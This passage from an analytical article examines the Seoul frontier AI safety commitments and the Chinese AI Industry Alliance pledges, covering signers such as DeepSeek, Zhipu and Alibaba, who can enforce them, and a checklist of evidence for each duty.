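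The reader is right on the more important point. The published text does not list which companies signed, so no company is conspicuously absent from it. In January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signers of the 2024 commitments but gave no number for the 2025 framework. DeepSeek's absence is therefore no evidence that it refused anything. The reader also says DeepSeek took part in the July disclosures, which would suggest that it did not refuse, but the only support for this is the reader's word and a link to CAICT's site.

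Even the Future of Life Institute mixes up the two texts in its 2026 grading sheets. It lists DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba under the framework "last updated" in July 2025 but gives 2024 as the year they signed. It also quotes the clause on misuse in high-risk scenarios, which did not exist in 2024. A critic who accused DeepSeek of breaking that clause would be holding it to a promise that no published record shows it made.

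DeepSeek's main weakness is its record on the commitments it did sign. The panel found little or nothing of substance to assess in its risk testing. By contrast, the panel praised Alibaba for disclosing how its model tends to misbehave, which is the kind of information about limits and risks that Commitment V calls for. DeepSeek also did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, but the commitment doesn't require that, so not answering is not itself a breach. Judging DeepSeek fairly requires comparing the documents for each of its models with what the company knew at the time.

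### Who can check a promise or punish a breach

Neither document sets a penalty or appoints a judge. The database AGORA marks the Alliance commitments as "enacted", but its summary describes them as encouraging self-regulation, and no court could fine a company under them. Pressure has to come from elsewhere, and several groups have some:

- The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul list and could criticise a signer that has published nothing. The text gives them no procedure for removing one.
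- CAICT can ask Alliance signers for reports, publish or withhold their entries and, through its testing business, award or refuse certificates that help them sell.
- Chinese regulators can act when a broken promise also breaks a law. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, providers must remove unlawful content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.
- Customers can sometimes sue if a service agreement contains a false statement about a model. A vague warning in the same agreement will protect the company more than the customer.
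- Investors gained some leverage when Zhipu prepared listing papers for Hong Kong, where a company can be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus. A survey answer carries no such risk.
- Researchers and journalists can test products, look for missing documents and compare one year's answers with the next.

CAICT is in the strongest position to check Alliance signers, but it also has reasons to be lenient with them. It drafted the commitments, runs the site for disclosures and sells tests to some of the signers. A public finding that a large signer had misled it would damage a customer and CAICT's own project. This is a good reason to have another organisation test the disclosures, though it doesn't show that CAICT would hide a breach.

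Staff inside a company often know about a breach first, and they need a safe way to report it. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The institute found no clear channel at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek. It knew of no reported case of retaliation at Zhipu or DeepSeek, but that means little when staff have no clear channel for reporting.

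The law increasingly backs the American signers' promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. China's reporting rules are also binding, but they cover unlawful content and the misuse of services. The institute notes that they are not directly tied to catastrophic risks. Zhipu's duty to explain its thresholds still comes only from its Seoul signature.

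### How much weight does ministry backing give the pledge?

Singer argues that the Alliance commitments carry particular weight because a ministry's institute backs them and the Alliance's earlier recommendations came before regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

The record since then partly supports him. Within seven months of the first signing, when there were at most 22 signers, eighteen companies had published their practices. None of the three Chinese companies on the Seoul list is known to have published a framework. Chinese companies evidently respond better to a request from CAICT than to a deadline set by two foreign governments. The comparison favors the Alliance text, though, because picking two or three good examples is far easier than committing to a limit that could stop a release.

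CAICT has also started work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems, with specific requirements for organisation, procedures and prevention. These are the subjects of Commitment I. Chinese industry standards are often voluntary, but regulators and buyers can refer to them, so the standard could plausibly turn a vague promise into a firm obligation.

The argument is weaker as a forecast. Two regulations are a small sample, and pledges that led to nothing are easy to forget. Both regulations dealt with online content, which the Chinese government wanted to control in any case, so AIIA's recommendations may have preceded the regulations without causing them. Binding rules can also be introduced without an earlier pledge. The July 2026 regulation on chatbots that imitate people deals with emotional dependence, a harm absent from the Alliance text.

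The Carnegie Endowment judged in June 2025 that Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions, while growth remained the priority at home. Carnegie proposed the Shanghai conference that July as an early test of whether concrete commitments would follow. CnAISDA's members launched a new text there without any company signatures, so the test was at best partly met.

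Ministry backing is therefore a good reason to expect companies to answer CAICT's questions, but a much weaker reason to believe their answers. It does not help with severe risks, which CAICT's pledge does not cover.

### A checklist for each duty

For each duty, a reader can separate what outsiders have confirmed from what only the company claims and what is missing. Missing evidence proves a breach only where the duty is to publish something, such as a safety framework, because a company may have tested a model thoroughly without saying so. Except for the framework itself, the Seoul rows apply in full only to frontier models.

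| Duty | Evidence to look for | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, opening: safety framework | A dated document, in the company's own name, with severe risks, thresholds and responses | A signature, a survey answer or a template for the industry |
| Seoul I: assess risks | An assessment from before deployment that covers foreseeable misuse | Scores on general tests |
| Seoul II: set thresholds | A limit that a tester could measure, with reasons and examples | "Unacceptable risk" |
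| Seoul III–IV: mitigate and decide | A comparison of the remaining risk with the threshold, and the name of whoever decided | A fixed delay or a list of filters |
| Seoul V–VI: improve methods, assign roles and resources | Changes in testing methods, named roles, staff numbers | The name of a team |
| Seoul VII: report to the public | Regular reports on I–VI, with a reason for each omission | "Company confidential" |
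| Seoul VII: inform trusted actors | Confirmation that the company shared fuller information, and with whom | An internal policy that it has never used |
| Seoul VIII: explain what outsiders do | Names of evaluators and the access they had, or a statement that there were none | Silence |
| Alliance I: manage risk | A designated leader, specialised teams, a stated baseline, measures for open releases | A plan without a baseline |
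| Alliance II: test models | Dated tests before each release or update, with results for the fields of use | A certificate without results |
| Alliance III: protect data | Checks for poisoned data, access controls, a record of leaks and repairs | Encryption alone |
| Alliance IV: protect infrastructure | Dates of penetration tests, weaknesses found and repaired, a tested emergency procedure | A list of security tools |
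| Alliance V: disclose | Governance measures, and limits and risks specific to each model | "The model may make mistakes" |
| Alliance VI: research | Published findings on bias and loss of control in agents or robots | An announcement that research is under way |
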